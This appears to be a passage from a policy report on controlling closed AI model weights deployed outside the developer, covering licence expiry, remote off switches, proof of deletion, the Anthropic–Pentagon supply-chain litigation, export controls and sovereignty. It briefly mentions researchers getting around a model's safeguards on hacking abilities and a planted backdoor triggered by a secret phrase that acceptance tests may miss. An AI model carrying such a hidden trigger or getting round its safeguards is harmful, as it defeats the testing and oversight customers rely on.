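|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cloud region | Cloud provider | Developer and provider; on classified systems, also the agency | The provider can, if its staff can reach the region; the developer has to ask it | Cloud provider |
| Vendor-run installation | Cloud provider | Developer and provider; the customer only if its contract says so | Probably, through the provider, while the connection works | Cloud provider |
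| Sealed appliance, connected | Vendor | Vendor; the customer by keeping the connection open | Probably, by failing the machine's attestation | Vendor, by withdrawing the key |
| Sealed appliance, air-gapped | Operators on site | Vendor and the customer's security officers | No | Operators on site |
| Customer-run licence | Customer | Developer, by supplying the files, and customer | No, unless the software has to contact the developer | Customer |

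A licence can also expire automatically on a set date. A licence key is usually a small file that contains the customer's name, an end date and the developer's digital signature. When the serving program starts, it checks the signature and doesn't run if the computer's clock is past the end date. The customer can't edit the date without invalidating the signature. Behind an air gap, however, the customer controls the clock and could set it back. A sealed appliance can prevent this with a tamper-resistant clock, or by requiring a newly signed file every month.

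When a customer runs the model itself, an expiry date in the licence does little to prevent use after that date. The program that runs the model checks the date, but a customer with readable weight files can load them into a different program. Revoking a download key, like the one Cohere's customers use to get its containers, can block further downloads but wouldn't necessarily stop a container that is already running.

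### Switching off from a distance

On an ordinary cloud service, the supplier can switch a model off within minutes. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down access to its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government imposed export controls on them, Masnick wrote on the technology blog Techdirt. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the episode to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. AWS could probably switch off Claude in an AI Factory too, since it runs both Bedrock and the access controls, but Anthropic would have to ask AWS to do it.

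Google's connected appliance also has something close to an off switch, although Google doesn't call it one. Its virtual machines shut down after 30 minutes without Google's attestation service, so Google could presumably stop a server by no longer approving it. The customer accepts this dependence when it installs the machine, and Google wouldn't need its consent again. Google can't stop an air-gapped system remotely, but its operators could turn one off by hand if they were allowed into the site.

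### Proving that every copy is gone

When a licence ends, the customer must delete the model but usually has to provide at most a certificate of deletion. The person who signs it can search for remaining copies by hashing each weight file and looking for matches on every disk and in every backup catalogue. This search finds renamed copies but misses any that someone has compressed, encrypted or saved at lower numerical precision, because each of these changes the hash.

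Backups can stop even an honest customer from deleting the weights on time. Many organisations protect themselves from ransomware by keeping backups that nobody can alter or delete for a fixed period. If a bank keeps such backups for a year and its nightly backup has included the weights, it can't delete those copies within the five or seven days that Cohere and Mistral allow. The simplest solution is to leave the weights out of the backups, since the developer can supply them again after a disk failure.

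Erasing a decryption key is a better method than finding and deleting every copy of the weights. The customer stores the weights only in encrypted form, and a hardware security module holds the only key. Erasing that key makes every encrypted copy useless, including those on forgotten backup tapes, and the module can sign a statement confirming the erasure. This works well for a sealed appliance, but under a customer-run licence it works only if nobody ever saved a readable copy, and the customer can't prove that nobody did.

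In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a stricter test for a single machine, a "proof of secure erasure" for small devices. The checker sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, then asks for a result that the device can compute only if it has kept all the data. A correct answer shows that the memory has no room for anything else. Google's certified server has about 92 terabytes of drives for the virtual machines' data, so filling them would take eight and a half days at 1 gigabit per second, or about two hours at 100 gigabits per second. The checker would also have to make sure that the server couldn't pass the data to another machine. The test would still cover only that server, and the developer wants to know about every disk the customer owns.

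Nobody can prove that all copies of a model are gone once a customer has held readable weights. On a classified network, the developer usually can't attend the deletion. When the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude in March 2026, Anthropic had no access to the systems and would have had to rely on the department or its contractors to confirm that the weights were gone. The order was to remove Anthropic's products, and no public document appears to certify that the weight files were destroyed.

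The customer may also want the supplier to stay for a while. In a post on 27 February, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to do it. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it wasn't helpful in the meantime. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting Claude for up to six more months while barring other contractors from using it.

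### The Pentagon's fear of interference

The government's whole written case for the designation was Emil Michael's four-page memo of 2 March, which he finished after Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced their measures. Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also described a risk of "drift", in which the model gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data.

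Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, contradicted this in a sworn declaration. He said that the company has no back door into deployed models and no remote kill switch, and that an update needs approval from both the government and the cloud provider. The California court found that the government hadn't rebutted Anthropic's evidence on these points. Once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" it, and the government identified no technical way to do so in its record. The drift theory fails because fixed weights don't take in new data.

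The government changed its argument in a later filing, saying that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy views into a model before handing it over. This claim about training is much more plausible than the one about remote access, because whoever trains a model decides what it tends to refuse.

But any developer could do the same. Once the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals, its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

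### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth's determination of 3 March relied on two statutes. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of them, 41 U.S.C. 4713, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to do so. According to Clearinghouse, it weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. Axios explained that the two rulings together meant Anthropic couldn't take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

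| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | No access after deployment | Enough influence through training new versions |
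| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | A later chance was enough |
| Result | Set aside the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252. Congress passed that law in 2010 to deal with attacks on military systems, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

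She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. His 27 February post barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence. Section 3252 allows him to keep a supplier out of certain sensitive systems but not to order a boycott.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

At the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges seemed to favour the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They formed the majority in September, and Katsas wrote the opinion.

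The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges used dictionary definitions for two verbs in the statute, reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a developer that shapes a model so that it won't perform a lawful military task is manipulating it to deny a function.

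The majority reasoned that Anthropic didn't need a kill switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges also let Hegseth break completely with Anthropic without examining each contractor's use of Claude to see whether a milder measure would do.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other words in the list, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it wouldn't allow. In her view, Congress did not write the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

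Her reading seems better, because a word at the end of a list normally takes some of its meaning from the rest of the list. The majority's definitions would cover a very wide range of normal business conduct. A connected appliance that stops when it can't reach its vendor, or a licence key with an end date, would fit them more easily than Claude Gov, which Anthropic couldn't stop at all. The Pentagon is unlikely to designate every supplier that uses expiring licence keys, but the majority left that largely to the secretary's judgment. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the precedent "troubling", but it had joined a brief on Anthropic's side.

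### Why the results differed

Both the California court and the D.C. Circuit dealt with access and training. In California, Judge Lin considered the theory that Anthropic might alter a model in advance and found nothing in the record to suggest it would. She noted that the Pentagon can test every new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit did not find that Anthropic had any secret access.

The difference in the statutes' wording explains more. Influence through training isn't enough under a law that requires an adversary who might subvert a system, unless there is some evidence of hostility. But it can be enough under a law that covers any person who might control a system so as to deny a use, when the company has already said which uses it will refuse. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit majority also saw this distinction and had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions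 under section 3252, whose definition it considered narrower.

The two courts disagreed over free speech while applying the same Constitution to mostly the same facts, so different statutes can't explain the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit relied on the order of events. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority points out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a $200 million agreement in 2025 and acted only after the company refused the "all lawful uses" clause.

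Judge Lin interpreted the same history in the opposite way. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the private talks had stayed polite. She concluded that the publicity was what had changed.

The refusal explains the timing better, since Hegseth had set a deadline and acted when it passed. But the company's public statements probably played some part too, because Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

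The courts also differed over how much to trust the government. The D.C. Circuit said that assessments of national security call for "more deference". Judge Lin agreed that the government is owed deference on such questions, but she looked for evidence behind the assessment and found little. She also saw no urgency that could justify skipping advance notice. The D.C. Circuit saw a need to move quickly and held that Anthropic had lost nothing, because it got the Pentagon's materials on 19 March and Hegseth considered and rejected its response on 3 June.

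### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress had itself explained which threats it had in mind.

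The court hadn't ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, so three examples in eight years are modest support for that forecast. The designation under section 4713 stands until a court rules otherwise.

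### For and against an off switch

For a developer, a remote off switch is the only remedy that works faster than a lawsuit. It lets the developer immediately stop a ministry from using the model to profile journalists, instead of spending a year in court. If attestation fails in a suspicious way, the developer can withhold the key before an attacker gets any further. The switch also gives the customer more reason to follow the usage policy, since the customer knows that a breach can lead to an immediate shutdown.

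Switching off a deployed model offers limited protection against theft, because a thief who has broken an appliance's seal can copy a terabyte to a neighbouring machine in 80 seconds, before anyone would react.

The customer has good reasons to object to a switch that lets the developer stop misuse. A false alarm could stop a hospital's records system. A government could order the developer to use the switch, and a criminal who stole the developer's signing keys could shut down every customer at once. An army also risks its supplier using the switch because of moral doubts, which are most likely to arise when a failure would do the most harm.

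Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the military version of this argument. His was the only one of the sixteen outside briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that supported the government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticises Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He has a point about planning, because a commander who isn't sure a tool will work has to prepare as if it won't, even if the supplier never interferes.

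Anthropic had given up the switch, and with it any means of enforcing its two bans, but the Pentagon still treated it as a supplier that might interfere. This makes the choice harder for other developers. Keeping the switch for that reason would probably be a mistake, though, because a real switch would have given the government the evidence it lacked in California.

### Terms in between

The simplest compromise is to require periodic approval from the developer but let the appliance run for a grace period without it. An approval service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A 72-hour grace period would cover all nine hours even if they came at once, but the developer would need three days to stop misuse. Google's 30 minutes heavily favours the developer, while a hospital might insist on a month.

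A contract can also fix the model version. The customer records hashes of the weights and surrounding software, and the developer promises not to replace either without consent. This rules out covert changes to a running system. But a fixed model becomes outdated, as the D.C. Circuit observed, so the customer also needs a right to later versions.

Acceptance tests make those later versions safer to adopt. The customer runs the new model beside the old one on the customer's own work, switches over only if the results are good enough, and keeps the old model in case it has to go back. If the new model wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, a test of 300 random ones has about a 95% chance of catching at least one refusal. For a fault that affects one request in 10,000, the same chance takes about 30,000 requests. Testing may never reveal a fault that someone has planted to appear only when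 a prompt contains a secret phrase.

Jointly held keys are a more ambitious solution. The developer, the customer and a neutral trustee each hold a share of a key, and a shutdown order is valid only if two of them take part. The key is the point where a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party's share is a different point on that line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but one share alone reveals nothing about the key. The developer couldn't switch the model off alone, but it could with the trustee's support, even if the customer wanted to protect an abusive programme.

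An arbitrator could be the trustee in a commercial dispute. A defence ministry would want someone with a security clearance, and would probably reject anyone it couldn't overrule in wartime. The customer also has the appliance in its building, so the arrangement fails if the customer can break the appliance's seal. None of the published terms for these products includes a trustee arrangement.

Claude Gov already had much of this. The deployed version was fixed, the Pentagon tested each new one before approving it, and Anthropic had no off switch to share. The contract could have dealt with the majority's point about amber by guaranteeing new versions for several years, with no new refusals unless the Pentagon agreed. That would have addressed the fear of interference, but not the dispute over the two bans, which Anthropic wanted to keep and the Pentagon wanted to remove.

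## Foreign governments, export rules and dependence on a supplier

The Pentagon feared that an American developer might interfere with a model on its networks. A foreign ministry also has to worry that the developer's government could order the developer to interfere. The developer faces a new risk too when its weights go abroad, because the host government can send police to the building where they are stored.

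If Claude's weights were in an AWS AI Factory at a Turkish bank, both the Turkish and US governments could give orders to the people operating the system, though the encryption would work the same way as in the US. A Turkish court could order the seizure of a rack, and Turkish law would bind the AWS staff on site. If somebody copied the weights, Anthropic would probably need a Turkish judge to stop it, whatever an American court had ruled. The US government could forbid AWS to supply the bank, and American investigators could demand the bank's data from AWS.

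### Three meanings of sovereignty

Sellers use "sovereign" to mean several things. According to Cohere's *Sovereign AI in Germany*, one in three business leaders in a survey Cohere commissioned struggled to explain sovereign AI in their own words. SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign AI* (2026) lists five concerns: the data's location, control of the encryption keys, the choice of model, day-to-day operation and exposure to costs. For closed models, the main questions are where the data stays, who operates the system, and whether the customer could continue without the supplier.

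| Offer | Does the data stay in the country? | Does the customer operate it? | Could the customer continue without the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in an AWS AI Factory | Mostly; prompts stay on site, but management runs through an AWS region that may be abroad | No; AWS does | No |
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped racks | Yes | No; Google does, inside a site the customer guards | Perhaps for a while; nobody can stop it remotely, but it needs Google's operators and updates |
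| A Mistral model under a customer-run licence | Yes, if the customer's servers are there | Yes | Technically yes, but the customer must delete the model when the licence ends |

All three offers handle data well and differ most on continuity. A buyer can test continuity before signing by asking the supplier to disconnect a trial system and keep its staff away for a week. The test should include a restart, because a sealed system may run for months and then fail to get its decryption key after a power cut.

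In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Although the case did not involve AI, it was a warning to European governments that a supplier under the same legal pressure could also withdraw a model.

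### The 2025 rule on model weights

The US came close to requiring export licences for the weights of its strongest closed models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the rule created an export category, 4E091, for closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Running 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

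Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS intended to refuse most applications but approve those for listed allies, including Australia, Canada, France and Germany. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted open models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Exempting those closed models was sensible, because there is little point in restricting a model's export when anyone can download a better one.

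BIS wanted developers to store the most advanced weights abroad "only under stringent security conditions" (quoted by King & Spalding). It would probably have refused to let an American company give its best weights to a bank in Turkey. One of the exceptions might have let a trusted American cloud provider hold the weights there instead.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it. Officials had instructions not to enforce the rule in the meantime (Thompson Hine, 2025), but it remained in the regulations until a new regulation took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) confirms that the new regulation removed most of the old rule, including category 4E091. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91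 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists other deletions, among them the definition of "model weights".

### What governs weights sent abroad now

As of early December 2026, no general US rule requires an export licence for a file just because it contains the weights of a powerful model. Older, broader restrictions remain, such as those on embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and military-intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. A developer would be unwise to assume that weights are exempt from these.

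According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long treated making software available for download outside the US as an export. It traditionally did not treat a foreign user's remote use of software on an American server as an export, provided the user couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that reasoning, moving Claude's weights onto a machine in Turkey would be an export even if the bank could never read them, but answering the bank's prompts from Virginia would not.

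The Commerce Department departed from this position in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. The letter followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

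Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies and its rules about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. It also points out that a bill then before Congress would have given BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS didn't already have it. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

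The government lifted the requirement on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models. Because Anthropic reached an agreement instead of fighting the letter, it is harder to say whether the letter was lawful.

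The letter matters more to a foreign buyer than the category that no longer exists, because Commerce can use a letter to restrict one company's models overnight, without first publishing a rule. A Turkish bank using Fable in an AI Factory that June would presumably have lost access to it, as everyone else did. It would have kept Claude Opus, which the letter didn't cover. A buyer abroad should therefore make sure its applications also work with an older model.

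### Chips as an indirect control

The November regulation still affects where closed models can run, because it controls advanced chips. Sending them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand requires a licence unless the recipient or end user has its headquarters in the US. Two of the three organisations Amazon named as interested in on-premises Claude, Forlex and Petrobras, are Brazilian. An AI Factory in Brazil might be exempt because AWS would install and operate the chips, but a lawyer would need to confirm who counts as the end user.

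If Petrobras bought its own Nvidia servers to run a model from Mistral or Cohere, the seller would generally need a licence. The rule therefore makes it easier for Brazilian customers to choose the arrangement that leaves them most dependent on an American company.

Chips also need a licence if they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H200 has about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips, or 95 servers like the one Google certifies for Gemini. A bank with one appliance is far below this, but a national AI centre that rents out spare capacity could exceed it.

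### The American AI exports programme

The US government also promotes exports of American AI. Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers. According to the International Trade Administration, each package had to include chips, data systems, models, applications and "security and cybersecurity measures for AI models and systems". That list sets no minimum standard for protecting model weights.

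According to Pillsbury, the model's owner must be at least 51% American-owned and controlled. Open models from other countries can qualify if an American company provides support for them. Baker Botts lists faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit among the benefits. Both would be useful for chips, but faster reviews don't help with model weights that need no licence.

By November, Commerce had chosen 33 groups, and the programme had been renamed "American SI Exports", with SI short for superintelligence (Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026), 19 companies lead the groups. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil had warned against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway (2026,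 in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*). A stronger programme could have made faster licensing conditional on a published standard for protecting weights.

### Weights in the Gulf and in Germany

Individual deals contain more security conditions, but their texts are mostly secret. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024. The two companies also signed a binding contract on security and responsible use, which they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement and negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

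Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described some of the terms to Reuters the following month. G42 would have to check who its customers were and keep Chinese firms from training models on the technology. Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Smith said a later phase might involve sending model weights to the Emirates, but that nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while in use. One idea was a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data centre with its own entry restrictions.

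Model weights have since gone to the Emirates. In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using chips there to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It also announced further capacity through Khazna, G42's data-centre company, so Microsoft will run models in a building that its partner controls. Microsoft hasn't said whether it built the inner vault.

OpenAI for Countries began in May 2025. It helps governments build data centres and offers their citizens versions of ChatGPT. Its first project was Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate. OpenAI promised to keep improving the physical security of data centres and the controls on its models, but published no detailed standard. The UAE promised the US government, in a wider agreement also made in May 2025, that it would align its national security rules with American ones and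 prevent the diversion of American technology.

A newer agreement with Qatar may work similarly. The U.S. Department of Commerce's summary of the deal, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), describes exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars but doesn't mention model weights.

OpenAI for Germany hands over more of the operation. The German software company SAP and OpenAI announced it in September 2025 for public-sector workers, with a launch planned for 2026. The models were to run in Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that operates Microsoft's cloud software in German data centres. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips.

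| Deal | Do the weights leave US control? | Who guards them? | What did the host state promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | They leave the US, but an American company runs them | Microsoft, in some cases in a G42 company's building | Security rules aligned with American ones; no diversion of technology |
| OpenAI for Countries, in the UAE | As above, for any models that run there | OpenAI and Oracle, on a site built by G42 | The same |
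| OpenAI for Germany | Partly, since a German company operates the machines | Delos, with any technical seal unpublished | Nothing published about weights |

The German plan gives a company from the host country the most access to the machines, yet its public terms give the least detail about protecting the weights. OpenAI may trust SAP and the German courts enough not to need a special promise from the German government. It could also have Delos run the models in protected memory, but none of the companies has announced this.

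In the Gulf, American operators protect the weights well against ordinary thieves and careless local staff. They offer less protection against the host government, which could take over the site or order its own citizens to cooperate. The UAE has a strong reason not to do either, because it would lose access to the next generation of chips and models. That threat probably protects the developers more than arbitration in London would.

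### How far the CLOUD Act reaches

US law can also reach the customer's data. The CLOUD Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Congress passed the act in 2018 during a dispute over emails that Microsoft had stored in Ireland. To read the content of messages, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime.

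Suppose the FBI wants to see what an employee of a German bank has asked Claude in an AI Factory in Frankfurt. It serves a warrant on AWS, which says its staff can't read what is in the servers.

AWS could argue that it doesn't control data it can't reach. According to the Justice Department's guidance, the Act creates no new power to make companies decrypt data, so AWS could offer the encrypted files without decrypting them. AWS might also argue that a system reserved for one bank isn't a service to "the public", which is part of the legal definition of a remote computing service.

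The government could reply that AWS writes the firmware and can replace it, so AWS's lack of access is a choice. No higher court has settled whether a judge could order a company to write software that defeats its own protection. The FBI asked for such an order against Apple in 2016, to get into a dead attacker's iPhone, but withdrew the case after finding another way in. A different judge had refused a similar request that February. No reported decision appears to apply the CLOUD Act to an AI system of this kind. Cornelißen notes that AWS and Anthropic do not answer the question in their announcements.

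Under the EU's data-protection regulation, a foreign court order isn't sufficient grounds for handing over personal data unless an international agreement supports it. AWS could therefore face a penalty in one jurisdiction for obeying the other. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a judge to cancel or narrow some demands that conflict with foreign law, but only if the country concerned has an agreement with the US under the Act, as Britain does.

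A warrant for past prompts may produce little, because the model doesn't need to keep a prompt once it has answered. The bank is more exposed through any conversations it saves in AWS's public cloud. AWS can hand over those files, and investigators can read them if AWS also controls the keys. The bank can avoid most of this exposure by keeping records on its own disks or encrypting them with keys that never leave its building.

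Providers rarely promise more protection from foreign governments' data demands than they can deliver. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

### Microsoft's sovereign cloud

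Microsoft sells several products under the name "sovereign cloud". One runs in its ordinary European data centres, where staff living in Europe supervise remote access by engineers from elsewhere. National partner clouds, such as Delos in Germany and Bleu in France, put a local company in charge of operations. In Sovereign Private Cloud, the customer runs Microsoft's software on hardware in its own building and can keep it disconnected from outside networks.

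In February 2026, Microsoft extended the disconnected version to run large AI models through software called Foundry Local. The extension doesn't appear to cover OpenAI's closed models. The models Microsoft has publicly offered through Foundry Local, such as its own Phi, models from Mistral and DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, have downloadable weights. A buyer who sees OpenAI's name in the catalogue could easily mistake gpt-oss for the model behind ChatGPT.

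Microsoft already runs closed OpenAI models in isolated American clouds for Secret and Top Secret data, so the restriction isn't technical. Microsoft operates the machines in those clouds, whereas the customer operates the machines that run Foundry Local. A closed model on Foundry Local would therefore need either a seal like Google's or a licence that entrusts the weights to the customer.

In April 2025 Microsoft also promised to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. This is a better commitment than most customers get, but it covers Microsoft's own code and doesn't mention OpenAI's weights. A ministry using Delos could therefore have a working cloud but no GPT model. The ministry should ask for the weights to be stored in the same Swiss archive, though OpenAI would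 probably refuse.

### European and Canadian suppliers

A government that can't accept this dependence can buy from a domestic or regional company. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, covering the forces and several public bodies, including the atomic energy commission. It gives them access to Mistral's models, software and services on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement. The published summary doesn't cover how the ministry must protect the weights or what happens to them when the agreement ends.

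Although the model is under French control, the ministry still relies on an American supplier for hardware. In 2024 it ordered its classified AI supercomputer from Orange, the French telecoms company, and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise. If the US stopped exports, the existing machine and models could keep working, whereas a connected American service could stop within minutes. The ministry would have trouble only when it needed spare parts or a larger machine, so it would have months or years to find another supplier.

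In December 2024, Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in Canada, and in August 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the company to explore uses of its models in government. Canadian press reports named CoreWeave, an American company, as the operator of the data centre, so even a national champion may train its models on machines that a foreign company runs.

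Cohere also presents itself to German customers as a sovereign choice, and argues that sovereignty means more than keeping data within national borders. But in Germany it is a foreign supplier, subject to Canadian law. Cohere and Mistral both have offices in the US, and the CLOUD Act can apply to foreign companies that do enough business there. This exposure to foreign law matters much less when the customer runs the model itself, because the developer then has no prompts to hand over.

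For continuity, the licence terms matter more than the supplier's nationality. A French ministry with Mistral's weights on its own servers is well placed until the contract ends, when it may have to delete the weights. Open models avoid this problem, and a customer without its own hardware can rent them from a European host. Cornelißen mentions a new service from the German company Hetzner and Ergo, an open model that Amazon released in the same week as on-premises Claude.

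Many governments will want a stronger American model for at least some of their work. They can keep an open model installed beside it and give both the same small sample of real tasks every month. If the open model handles 90% of the tasks acceptably, the government knows roughly which work would stop if the American supplier left, and can decide whether it could manage without the other 10%.
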